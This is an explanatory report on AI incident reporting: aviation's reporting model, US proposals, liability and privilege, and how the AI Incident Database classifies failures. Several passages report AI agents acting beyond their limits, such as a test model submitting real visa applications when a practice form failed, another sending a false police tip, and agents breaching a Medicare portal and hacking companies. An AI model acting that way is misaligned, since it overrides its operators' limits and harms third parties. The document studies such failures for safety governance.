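# How oversight can support research into AI failures, assurance methods and incident databases

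## How oversight can support research into AI failures

An oversight regime is the set of laws, public bodies, standards and company rules under which someone other than the builders checks an AI system or its developer. Other industries have long had similar regimes. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane, train and boat accidents, and independent accountants audit the books of listed companies.

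An oversight regime can supervise research, as when a committee decides which experiments a laboratory may run and with what precautions. It can also bring about useful research that nobody would otherwise do, by funding it, making companies hand over the facts it needs, or protecting the people who do it. Supervision raises questions about permission and danger, while supporting research raises questions about what information comes in, who gets to see it, and whether anyone learns from it how AI systems fail.

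In practice, one body may do both. CSIRO's *Independent Oversight*, a page from Australia's national science agency, describes a review board of experts without conflicts of interest. The board assesses plans, monitors systems in operation and analyses failures or near misses. This analysis is a kind of research, because a board that works out why one system failed also learns something about similar systems.

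### Incidents, near misses, hazards and flaws

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm. The system need not have malfunctioned. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025)

One example of harm is a $25.6 million financial scam, in which the tools the criminals used may have worked exactly as designed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is a demonstrable weakness or unwanted behaviour, whether or not it has hurt anybody, such as a way of wording a request that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

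Assurance consists of evidence and argument that a system meets a stated safety claim, examined by someone independent enough to disagree. A developer that publishes its own passing test results has supplied the evidence, but an outsider still has to examine it.

Two public collections of AI failures distinguish incidents from near misses differently. The AI Incident Database, which gathers published accounts of such events, counts near misses as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. According to *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (AI Incident Database, 2026), the slides of a May 2026 talk, the database's founders chose "incident" over "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" because those words left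 out intended harm, and over "vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" because those were "not event-y". The database puts vulnerabilities, threats and hazards in a separate category, the "issue".

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents and hazards in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that has caused actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* separates the two because potential harm is a matter of probability and severity, whereas actual harm is a risk that has already come true.

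On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, and the Soviet Union did not retaliate. The AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 27 and includes the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) among its reports. But under the OECD definition it is a hazard, because it caused no harm, even though it could have led to nuclear war.

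Road traffic produces less dramatic cases. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) concerns a driverless taxi that narrowly missed a toddler on a crossing, and the monitor's automatically generated explanation classes it as a hazard. The AI Incident Database's *automated driving systems* page includes a shuttle that reportedly nearly struck a schoolgirl in Singapore (Incident 1832), but the database might not accept the toddler's case. Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that a worker switches off in time is therefore a near miss, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and stops usually is not. Whether the taxi case qualifies depends on why the taxi missed the child, which a short news story may not explain.

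Such facts are often missing. When coders sorted an early sample from the AI Incident Database, they marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Specialists also get the terms wrong. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the existing databases do not track near misses, although the AI Incident Database's definition covers them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues make the narrower and better supported complaint in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that AI has no widely adopted system for finding near misses, whereas mature high-risk industries look for them systematically. Reporting laws in the EU and California add their own, narrower categories.

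### Why tests before release miss failures

Before release, developers test their systems on fixed sets of tasks and by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Developers use these methods to look for failures that somebody has anticipated. Sidhu and colleagues point to hostile users, unplanned uses, and behaviour that emerges only when a system is in use. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon describe the spread of AI as a global experiment already under way, and argue that investigators should at least record the results.

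Tests are likely to miss rare failures simply because they include too few trials. Suppose a system fails harmfully once in a million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 realistic trials has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the failure. If the public then uses the system ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

Other failures originate outside the model. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal records, from June 2020 to February 2024, of incidents in the services that rent models such as GPT-4 to customers. Among the severe incidents analysed in depth, infrastructure problems caused 27.2 percent, configuration problems 24.5 percent and code bugs 21.5 percent. In some cases faulty processors made a model produce gibberish, a failure that testing the same model on healthy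 hardware would not have revealed.

Chen and colleagues also found that engineers or customers reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, while automatic monitors caught the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 percent. The monitors for the generative AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0 percent compared with 3.8 percent for the other services.

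Some of that gap probably exists because the technology was new. Of the AI services, 45.9 percent were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service, so the gap may have narrowed since. Part of it looks harder to remove, because a model that gives a fluent wrong answer doesn't return an error code or trip an alarm the way an unresponsive server does. Chen and colleagues found that users often reported such cases.

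Most of these failures were not incidents as the public databases define them. Atherton and McGregor exclude routine downtime, and 49.8 percent of the severe cases involved degraded performance, 35.7 percent failed deployments and only 14.5 percent invalid output. The records also come from a single company, Microsoft. But even with its own logs and monitors, Microsoft relied on people to report more than a third of the failures. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when harm is spread thinly over many people, a provider may have no way to detect it unless those people complain.

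### Why companies share too little

The Microsoft study collected hundreds of thousands of incident records but, because of company policy, reports normalised figures instead of the actual numbers. Readers can learn what share of incidents had a given cause, but not how often the service failed per user or per request.

A company has reason to be reticent because explaining a failure lets competitors correct their own systems and the public take precautions, while the company bears the embarrassment and the legal risk. Let *c* be the harm of disclosure to the company, *b* its own benefit, and *B* the benefit to everyone else. When *c* is greater than *b* but less than *b* + *B*, disclosure would benefit society but not the company, so the knowledge tends to stay private.

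Danley (2020) observed in *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* that planning for failure makes people uncomfortable, so they avoid talking about it. Frase and Dixon warn that organisations reporting voluntarily may withhold or trim their reports out of self-interest. Even an internal record carries legal risk if it later reaches a court. These claims are informed judgements rather than measurements, because nobody can count the reports that companies never wrote.

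Kolt and colleagues note that leading developers already release documents describing their models' capabilities and limits, though the developers largely choose the contents. Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Frase and Dixon point out that a report may reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit, or private details about a victim. They suggest giving the public summaries and trends, and reserving the analysis of individual cases for regulators and auditors.

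Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which developers receive safety information from others only if they contribute their own. In the terms above, this raises *b* but does little about *c*, and a company that expects to learn nothing from its rivals has little reason to join.

### Early proposals and the five means

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued for independent oversight of algorithms in a 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In his lecture slides *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), he divided the work into oversight of plans, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis, and called for open reporting of failures. He also opposed "hold harmless" contracts, which shield suppliers from liability. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), he asked whether a body modelled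 on the National Transportation Safety Board could do for algorithms what that board had done for aviation, or whether existing agencies, accounting firms or insurers could take on the task.

In 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. They proposed that independent auditors check risk assessments made before a system enters use, a trail of data from its operation, and its adherence to local rules. The data trail matters most for research. For this they had in mind something like an aircraft's flight recorder, together with a public repository of accidents and near misses.

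Falco and colleagues also addressed the incentive to hide mistakes. They suggested a compensation scheme in which injured people need not prove fault, so that firms could learn from errors without "fear of litigation". They also suggested tax relief for companies that undergo audits. The audits are the weak point because they would apply rules with only two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant, and such rules suit known dangers better than failures that nobody has yet listed. Falco and colleagues accepted that their framework still needed testing on working systems.

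An oversight regime can encourage research into AI failures in five main ways. Funding supports work that has little commercial return, such as developing better tests or maintaining a database. Compulsory reporting reveals failures that a company would prefer to keep to itself. Access to systems lets outsiders examine a model or its records without relying on the developer's account. Legal protection reduces the risk of punishment for people who look for faults, or admit them, in good faith. Publication allows other developers to correct the same fault and other researchers to check the analysis.

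The value of reporting rules depends on their details. Frase and Dixon use American banking as an example of how such a rule can go wrong. A 1970 law led to a highly structured report for every transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. A later amendment added reports of suspicious activity, with room for free text and categories that officials update as new trends appear. These reports are messier to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime. An AI reporting form with fixed categories could similarly miss new kinds of failure.

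These measures also depend on one another. If a compulsory report stays in a regulator's files, few people outside the regulator can learn from it. Researchers with a grant to study failures can do little while companies keep the records to themselves, and access to those records is of limited use if researchers risk a lawsuit by describing them.

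## Aviation's reporting system and US plans to copy it for AI

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken the controller's clearance to mean they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

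The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and regulates airlines, set up a programme for reporting close calls in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA still collects them through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. Proposals to copy aviation for AI borrow from both the ASRS and the NTSB.

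### From a pilot's mistake to a safety notice

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else involved in aviation can send NASA a report. Suppose an airline captain, taxiing at night, follows a faded line onto a runway without the controller's clearance. No other aircraft is near, and nobody is hurt. The captain describes the markings on NASA's form and writes their name and telephone number on a separate strip.

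Analysts at ASRS, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the report. They may call the captain to ask about the lighting or the wording of the clearance. They then date-stamp the strip and send it back, keep no record of the name, and remove other identifying details, such as the airline. The public database gives the date only as a month and the time only as a six-hour block of the day.

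If the analysts think the markings could mislead other crews, they alert the airport or the FAA, which can have the line repainted. NASA cannot require this itself. The captain's account may also appear in *Callback*, a monthly newsletter that thousands of pilots read.

The returned strip is useful if the FAA hears of the mistake from someone else, such as the controller. FAA rules forbid the agency from using the NASA report to punish the captain. The agency can still use other evidence to find that the captain broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the mistake was unintentional, the captain had no violation in the past five years, and the captain can use the strip to prove that the report was filed within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or events that show a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities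 with the names attached.

ASRS has received more than two million reports, according to Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who compared reporting systems across industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The total doesn't show how often pilots make mistakes, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about one airport could mean that it has become more dangerous or that pilots there are more willing to report.

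### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The NTSB can take control of wreckage, inspect records and compel witnesses to testify. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and often the pilots' union to help because they understand the aircraft, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers. It then publishes the facts, a "probable cause" and recommendations. In the TWA case, it attributed the crash to the crew's decision to descend early, which it traced to unclear air traffic control procedures. The FAA and the airlines could then change those procedures, which mattered more for the safety of later flights than blaming the crew.

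The board cannot fine anyone or order a change. Under federal rules, its investigations do not determine liability, and a statute keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can use its factual findings. A published finding of pilot error still places some blame on the pilot. But Wei and Heim credit the board's lack of regulatory power with making companies more cooperative. Companies also benefit from taking part because they see the evidence early.

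### What other industries add

In a study published at the AI conference AAAI, Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. The right-hand column shows how each applies to ASRS.

| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | People in aviation, to NASA |
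| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |

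A "situation" here is a hazard combined with external conditions in which it could do damage, such as a faded line on a taxiway that pilots are using at night.

Wei and Heim used these choices to compare American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. People are less likely to report their mistakes candidly to a regulator that fines those who do. Wei and Heim therefore suggest running separate systems for the two purposes, as aviation does.

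Near misses deserve particular attention because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. A system that collected only reports of serious injuries would have missed almost all of these incidents.

Compulsory reporting can work too, if the rules are precise. After US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also stolen the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. A careless exemption in an AI law would probably encourage companies to withhold reports in the same way.

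More reporting channels bring in more information, up to a point. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and one study estimated that its systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and the resulting data are hard to combine. Wei and Heim point to a simpler arrangement at the Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and many other incidents through one entry point and sends each to the right agency.

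The most discouraging case is rail, where the Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and hired NASA to run the copy, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. The railroads had the same neutral operator and much the same promise of confidentiality as the airlines, so those features alone do not explain aviation's success. Wei and Heim also credit the FAA with involving the industry in the design of ASRS from the start.

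The study probably makes reporting look better than it is, because it compares industries that already had robust reporting systems. It also does not compare the costs and benefits of reporting with those of other safety measures. It is a good guide to building a reporting system, but is less useful for judging whether one will work for AI.

### Where AI differs from aviation

Aircraft resemble one another and all do roughly the same thing, but AI systems don't. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, gives the examples of a camera that read a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and criminals who used face-swapping to get past a bank's identity checks. A warning about a confusing runway is useful to every pilot who lands there, but understanding one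 of these AI cases would teach an investigator little about the others.

Aviation and AI also differ in who sees the failures. Pilots have training, a professional duty to notice errors and a licence to protect, while most people who see an AI system fail are customers. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. A national AI reporting form would miss most such complaints unless companies passed them on.

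AI companies compete over the technical details that a useful report would contain. Their engineers are rarely unionised, whereas unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. The waiver that makes ASRS attractive would do little for an AI company, because it protects individuals from a regulator's penalties and an AI engineer has no government licence to lose. The company is more likely to worry about being sued by someone its product has hurt, which the FAA's waiver would not stop even in aviation.

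A promise of immunity cannot speed up the reporting of a failure that nobody has noticed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Immunity could have shortened the delay between discovering the tip and telling the police, but not the delay before the discovery.

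The comparison works best for AI agents in training or testing. Few companies do this work, and they have technical staff and detailed logs. Agents at different companies may also escape their limits for the same reason. Another of Anthropic's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete applications this way, and the department processed none of them.

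*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines "control incidents" and "control near-misses" for AI agents. It is a set of voluntary guidelines from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and it uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone else is harmed. A control near-miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so those actions alone do not make the event a control incident.

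These definitions would let companies report AI failures that could have caused harm but didn't, like a plane's wrong turn onto an empty runway. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, notify the government and share information publicly, but all of this is voluntary. Participation may therefore be low, as it is in the voluntary rail system, which has only 23 members.

### Proposals for a national system

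CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made one of the fullest proposals in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). Companies would have to report certain incidents, and other individuals and groups could report voluntarily under clear guidelines. The public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. A separate agency, similar to the NTSB, would investigate the most significant cases. CSET wanted a central authority to set minimum requirements for the contents of every report, because voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

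Each of the three channels captures incidents that the others can miss. Compulsory reports cover failures that companies would like to hide, voluntary reports add near misses below the legal threshold, and the public can report harms that a company has not noticed. The channels also produce many duplicate reports, which someone has to reconcile.

Other proposals would require less reporting. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Federation of American Scientists favour a voluntary national hub. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wants a national database that requires reports only for severe events such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street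 Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities.

The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would direct NIST to develop a programme for the voluntary reporting of AI flaws and to speed up their detection and monitoring. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced it as H.R. 9333 on 18 June 2026. According to a summary by the House Science Committee's Republicans, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would also consult the cybersecurity agency, support common definitions and technical standards, and help to develop a national database.

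The word "flaw" is broad here, and McGregor notes that the bill addresses vulnerabilities, failures, hazards, accidents, misuse and both safety and security incidents. Agreement on these terms would be useful even if few companies reported, because the existing databases could then exchange records more easily. According to an automatically generated summary by Quiver Quantitative, a financial data company, NIST would report to Congress on the programme within three years, and the bill contains no penalties.

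The House referred H.R. 9333 to its science committee. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Rival bills would make reporting mandatory. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Secretary. The FRONTIER Act would combine incident reporting with independent audits for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

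*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for going further than a voluntary scheme and requiring incident reporting by law, because it considers frontier AI a "security-critical" sector, like aviation, civilian nuclear power and hazardous life sciences research. If AI carries national security risks on that scale, it would make little sense to let each company decide whether to report them.

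The two camps disagree most sharply about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues that companies should generally report these through voluntary channels, and that broad compulsory rules could discourage them from sharing early warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends making near-miss reports compulsory. Kara points out that the public learned of recent escapes by AI agents through independent research and voluntary disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

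The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary but depends on many compulsory rules, so it does not settle whether AI incident reporting should be compulsory. Wei and Heim offer a possible compromise. They find broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, and note that such reports can still be compulsory. A law could therefore penalise a company for concealing a near miss but promise not to penalise it for the near miss itself.

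### Fear of lawsuits

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections and share them with the AI Incident Database. After eight years that had mostly not happened, and he blames liability. An injured person has to show harm to win damages, and their lawyers can demand in court any records a company kept of the harm its product did and why. This gives the companies that best understand AI failures the strongest reason not to document them.

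McGregor's main example comes from social media. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over addiction to their platforms, while about two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. He expects courts to treat AI systems as products in the same way. He adds that many companies already collect "incident analogues" such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm".

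Thierer thought that reporting could invite litigation, but Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that a company that took part in safety monitoring and fixed what it found would have evidence that it acted reasonably. Both may be right, because a record helps a company that fixed the problem and hurts one that knew about it and did nothing. But when engineers first write up a failure, nobody knows whether their company will fix it, so a cautious lawyer will plan for the possibility that it won't.

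Some companies disclosed a good deal in 2026. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed six more incidents along with the framework. Other disclosures came late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked.

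These cases weaken the claim that companies never share incidents, but they barely test McGregor's argument about lawsuits. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data, so few people had grounds to seek damages. A company volunteering its own analysis of how a chatbot contributed to a user's death would be a better test.

### Starting with security

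McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, in which someone attacks or exploits an AI system. Governments already share information about software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that this helps them. Collecting evidence that powerful companies have injured their customers is much harder politically. A government could first build up the staff and databases to handle security incidents, then expand to other incidents.

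Limiting the database to security incidents is politically sensible, but it would leave out many of the most important failures. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that in a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The database could therefore omit both the visa applications, which did not compromise any State Department system, and the companion chatbot case, which did not require a hacker.

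Security reporting practices also suit the rest of AI safety poorly. People who handle security reports tend towards secrecy because of the risk from attackers, whereas Wei and Heim consider sharing safety hazards essential to learning from them. An agency that began with security might become too secretive to do broader safety work well. Engineers can also often patch a security hole, but a model's tendency to behave badly is probabilistic and harder to remove. McGregor recognises some of these problems and asks governments to label collections of security reports clearly as security data, so that nobody mistakes them for a full record of AI harm.

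The Trump administration has moved towards security reporting first with threats and then with promises. In October 2026 its AI task force said that developers must report incidents involving their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

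By December the administration was instead offering companies protection, through a presidential memo that gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), a Korean account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the memo covers incidents that no law requires companies to disclose, and that companies remain responsible for repairing the damage. The aim is to extend the protections of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which lapsed for a time in 2025 and was due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

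Like the FAA's waiver, the memo encourages reports by limiting what regulators do with them. It does much less about the lawsuits that worry McGregor, because a president can restrict how agencies use reports, but only a statute can stop an injured person from suing or keep a document out of court.

### Privilege and the people harmed

American healthcare has such a statute, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under it, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved patient safety organisations, which study them and advise on improvements. The law makes this material privileged, so with narrow exceptions nobody can demand it in a lawsuit or use it as evidence. The privilege does not cover medical records or other documents that the hospital keeps separately, so a patient can still find out which drug a nurse gave, but usually not what the hospital's safety committee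 later concluded about it.

An AI law could work the same way. A company would send its root-cause analysis to an approved outside body, which would compare it with others and publish the general lessons. The company could describe the failure honestly, and its competitors would learn about the fault. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behavior, but it suggests that physicians do fear their reports being used in lawsuits.

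McGregor proposes a more private solution, in which in-house lawyers would turn incidents into new engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make that company's products safer, but other companies would not learn from the incidents. The legal protection is also uncertain. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged for it, because the bank would have needed such a report anyway. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of litigation may keep fewer records. If engineers report failures to lawyers by telephone instead, later engineers will have little to read about them.

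The main objection to any privilege is that it may hide evidence from the people who were hurt. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep defects from the public, which endangers later customers as well as the person suing. Patients have also gone to court over access to evidence. Florida's constitution gives them a right to see records of medical mistakes, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that hospitals could not use the 2005 law to withhold incident reports that Florida required them to keep.

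The objection is stronger for AI than for medicine. Another doctor can examine a patient, and the patient can obtain their medical record. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have only a few screenshots, while the company holds the logs, the model version and the safety settings. If privilege covered those as well as the company's analysis, the victim might be unable to show what the system did. A workable law would therefore protect the analysis, leave the underlying facts open to the court and require companies to keep the relevant records. GovAI recommends specifying what data frontier developers must preserve and piloting safe harbours for early, candid reports. The NTSB's work is already treated in roughly this way, since crash victims can use its factual findings in court but not its opinion of the cause.

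## The AI Incident Database

None of the American plans for a national AI incident system has become law, so the fullest public record of AI failures comes from a small nonprofit that relies mainly on news reports. McGregor began collecting cases in late 2018 in "a humble spreadsheet", according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, helped him turn it into a public website, which opened in November 2020. He and others later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it.

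The AI Incident Database is a tiny organisation. Its *About* page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and a voting board of three. Engineers come from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, which the database's *Blog* announced as a partner in February 2024. Anyone may submit a case, but the site credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so the database's contents depend heavily on what one person reads.

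The database is short of money. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and a jump in hosting costs that December. In November 2025 alone, visitors downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the database. McGregor doubts that charitable grants suit long-term maintenance and is looking for sponsors among companies that sell AI compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". This is a mild conflict of interest, since compliance firms gain when AI looks risky, but taking the money from AI developers would be a larger one.

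### From a court filing to an entry

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained many false citations and other legal errors, which opposing lawyers noticed. The firm apologised to the judge and admitted that AI had made up some of the material and that staff had not followed the firm's rules on using AI and checking citations. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 1558* (2026).

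An entry like this begins when someone pastes the web address, headline, author, date and full text of an article into a form and marks it as evidence of an incident or an issue. The database calls this source a report. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep the report's wording exactly as published, because it is the evidence that the entry summarizes.

An editor then asks five questions:

1. Did a specific event happen?
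2. Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows which one?
3. Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without that system?
4. Did somebody suffer harm, or come close to it?
5. Is the evidence good enough?

The bankruptcy motion passes all five. The bar for harm is fairly low. The firm later corrected the error, but it still counts because the court and the other parties had to deal with it. If a colleague had caught the false citations before the firm filed the motion, there would normally be no incident.

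Next, the editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. Reuters, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* all covered the apology, and the editors attached all three articles to one entry. If the judge fined the firm next year, the editors would add that news to the same entry. Without this rule, a widely covered failure would have many separate entries.

The editor also chooses a date, preferring the day of the event to the day it was reported, so Incident 1558 is dated 9 April even though Reuters published its story on 21 April. The editor then adds a description and the names of those involved. The entry lists the law firm as the deployer, and the court, the liquidators and the other parties among those harmed. It lists the developer only as "Generative AI developers" because the public sources do not name the tool. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to guess a developer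 from a law firm's client list.

The entry shows that a firm with written safeguards still filed invented citations, but not which model invented them, what the lawyer asked for or why the checks failed. The OECD's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026) covers the same event in an automatically generated summary and has the same gaps.

### Issues and variants

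The database at first accepted only incidents, and by 2022 it had a backlog of important reports that did not qualify. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of nine reports about Israeli facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. None identified a particular Palestinian whom the system had mistaken for someone else. Editors could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy, or rejected the reports and lost them. The new "issue" category let them keep the reports without deciding whether the system's existence was a harm. If a misidentification was later documented, they could open an incident and attach the reports to it.

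McGregor and colleagues also saw a legal use for this category. If a government penalised companies for failing to disclose incidents, a company unsure whether an event qualified as an incident could first report it as an issue and classify it later.

They also introduced the "variant", for a system that fails repeatedly in the same way. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors can file it under the original entry instead of researching it from scratch. This matters most for chatbots, which can repeat one mistake for thousands of users.

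The rule is hard to apply when nobody knows which system was involved. In that case, Atherton and McGregor advise linking the two events as related instead of calling one a variant of the other. So when another law firm files invented citations, the filing usually gets its own entry. Boies Schiller Flexner, which Incident 1558 lists among the harmed parties, appears in Incident 1555 for alleged citation errors in one of its own briefs.

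The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers May to July 2026, describes two Florida households that were each asked to pay a fake vet's bill and sent an AI-generated picture of their missing dog. The database counts these as two incidents (1477 and 1478). Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and the database counts this as one incident.

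### Problems the editors keep meeting

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and groups the difficult ones under four headings.

The most obvious difficulty is dating an incident. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and even less clear when the harm ended, since some of the families lost their children to foster care. An editor must also decide whether this was one incident or a separate incident for each family.

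News reports and official investigations often lump together crashes involving the same car model, without giving the technical details needed to tell their causes apart. Paeth and colleagues think any reporting system that must record every instance of harm will need a way to group similar ones with little effort.

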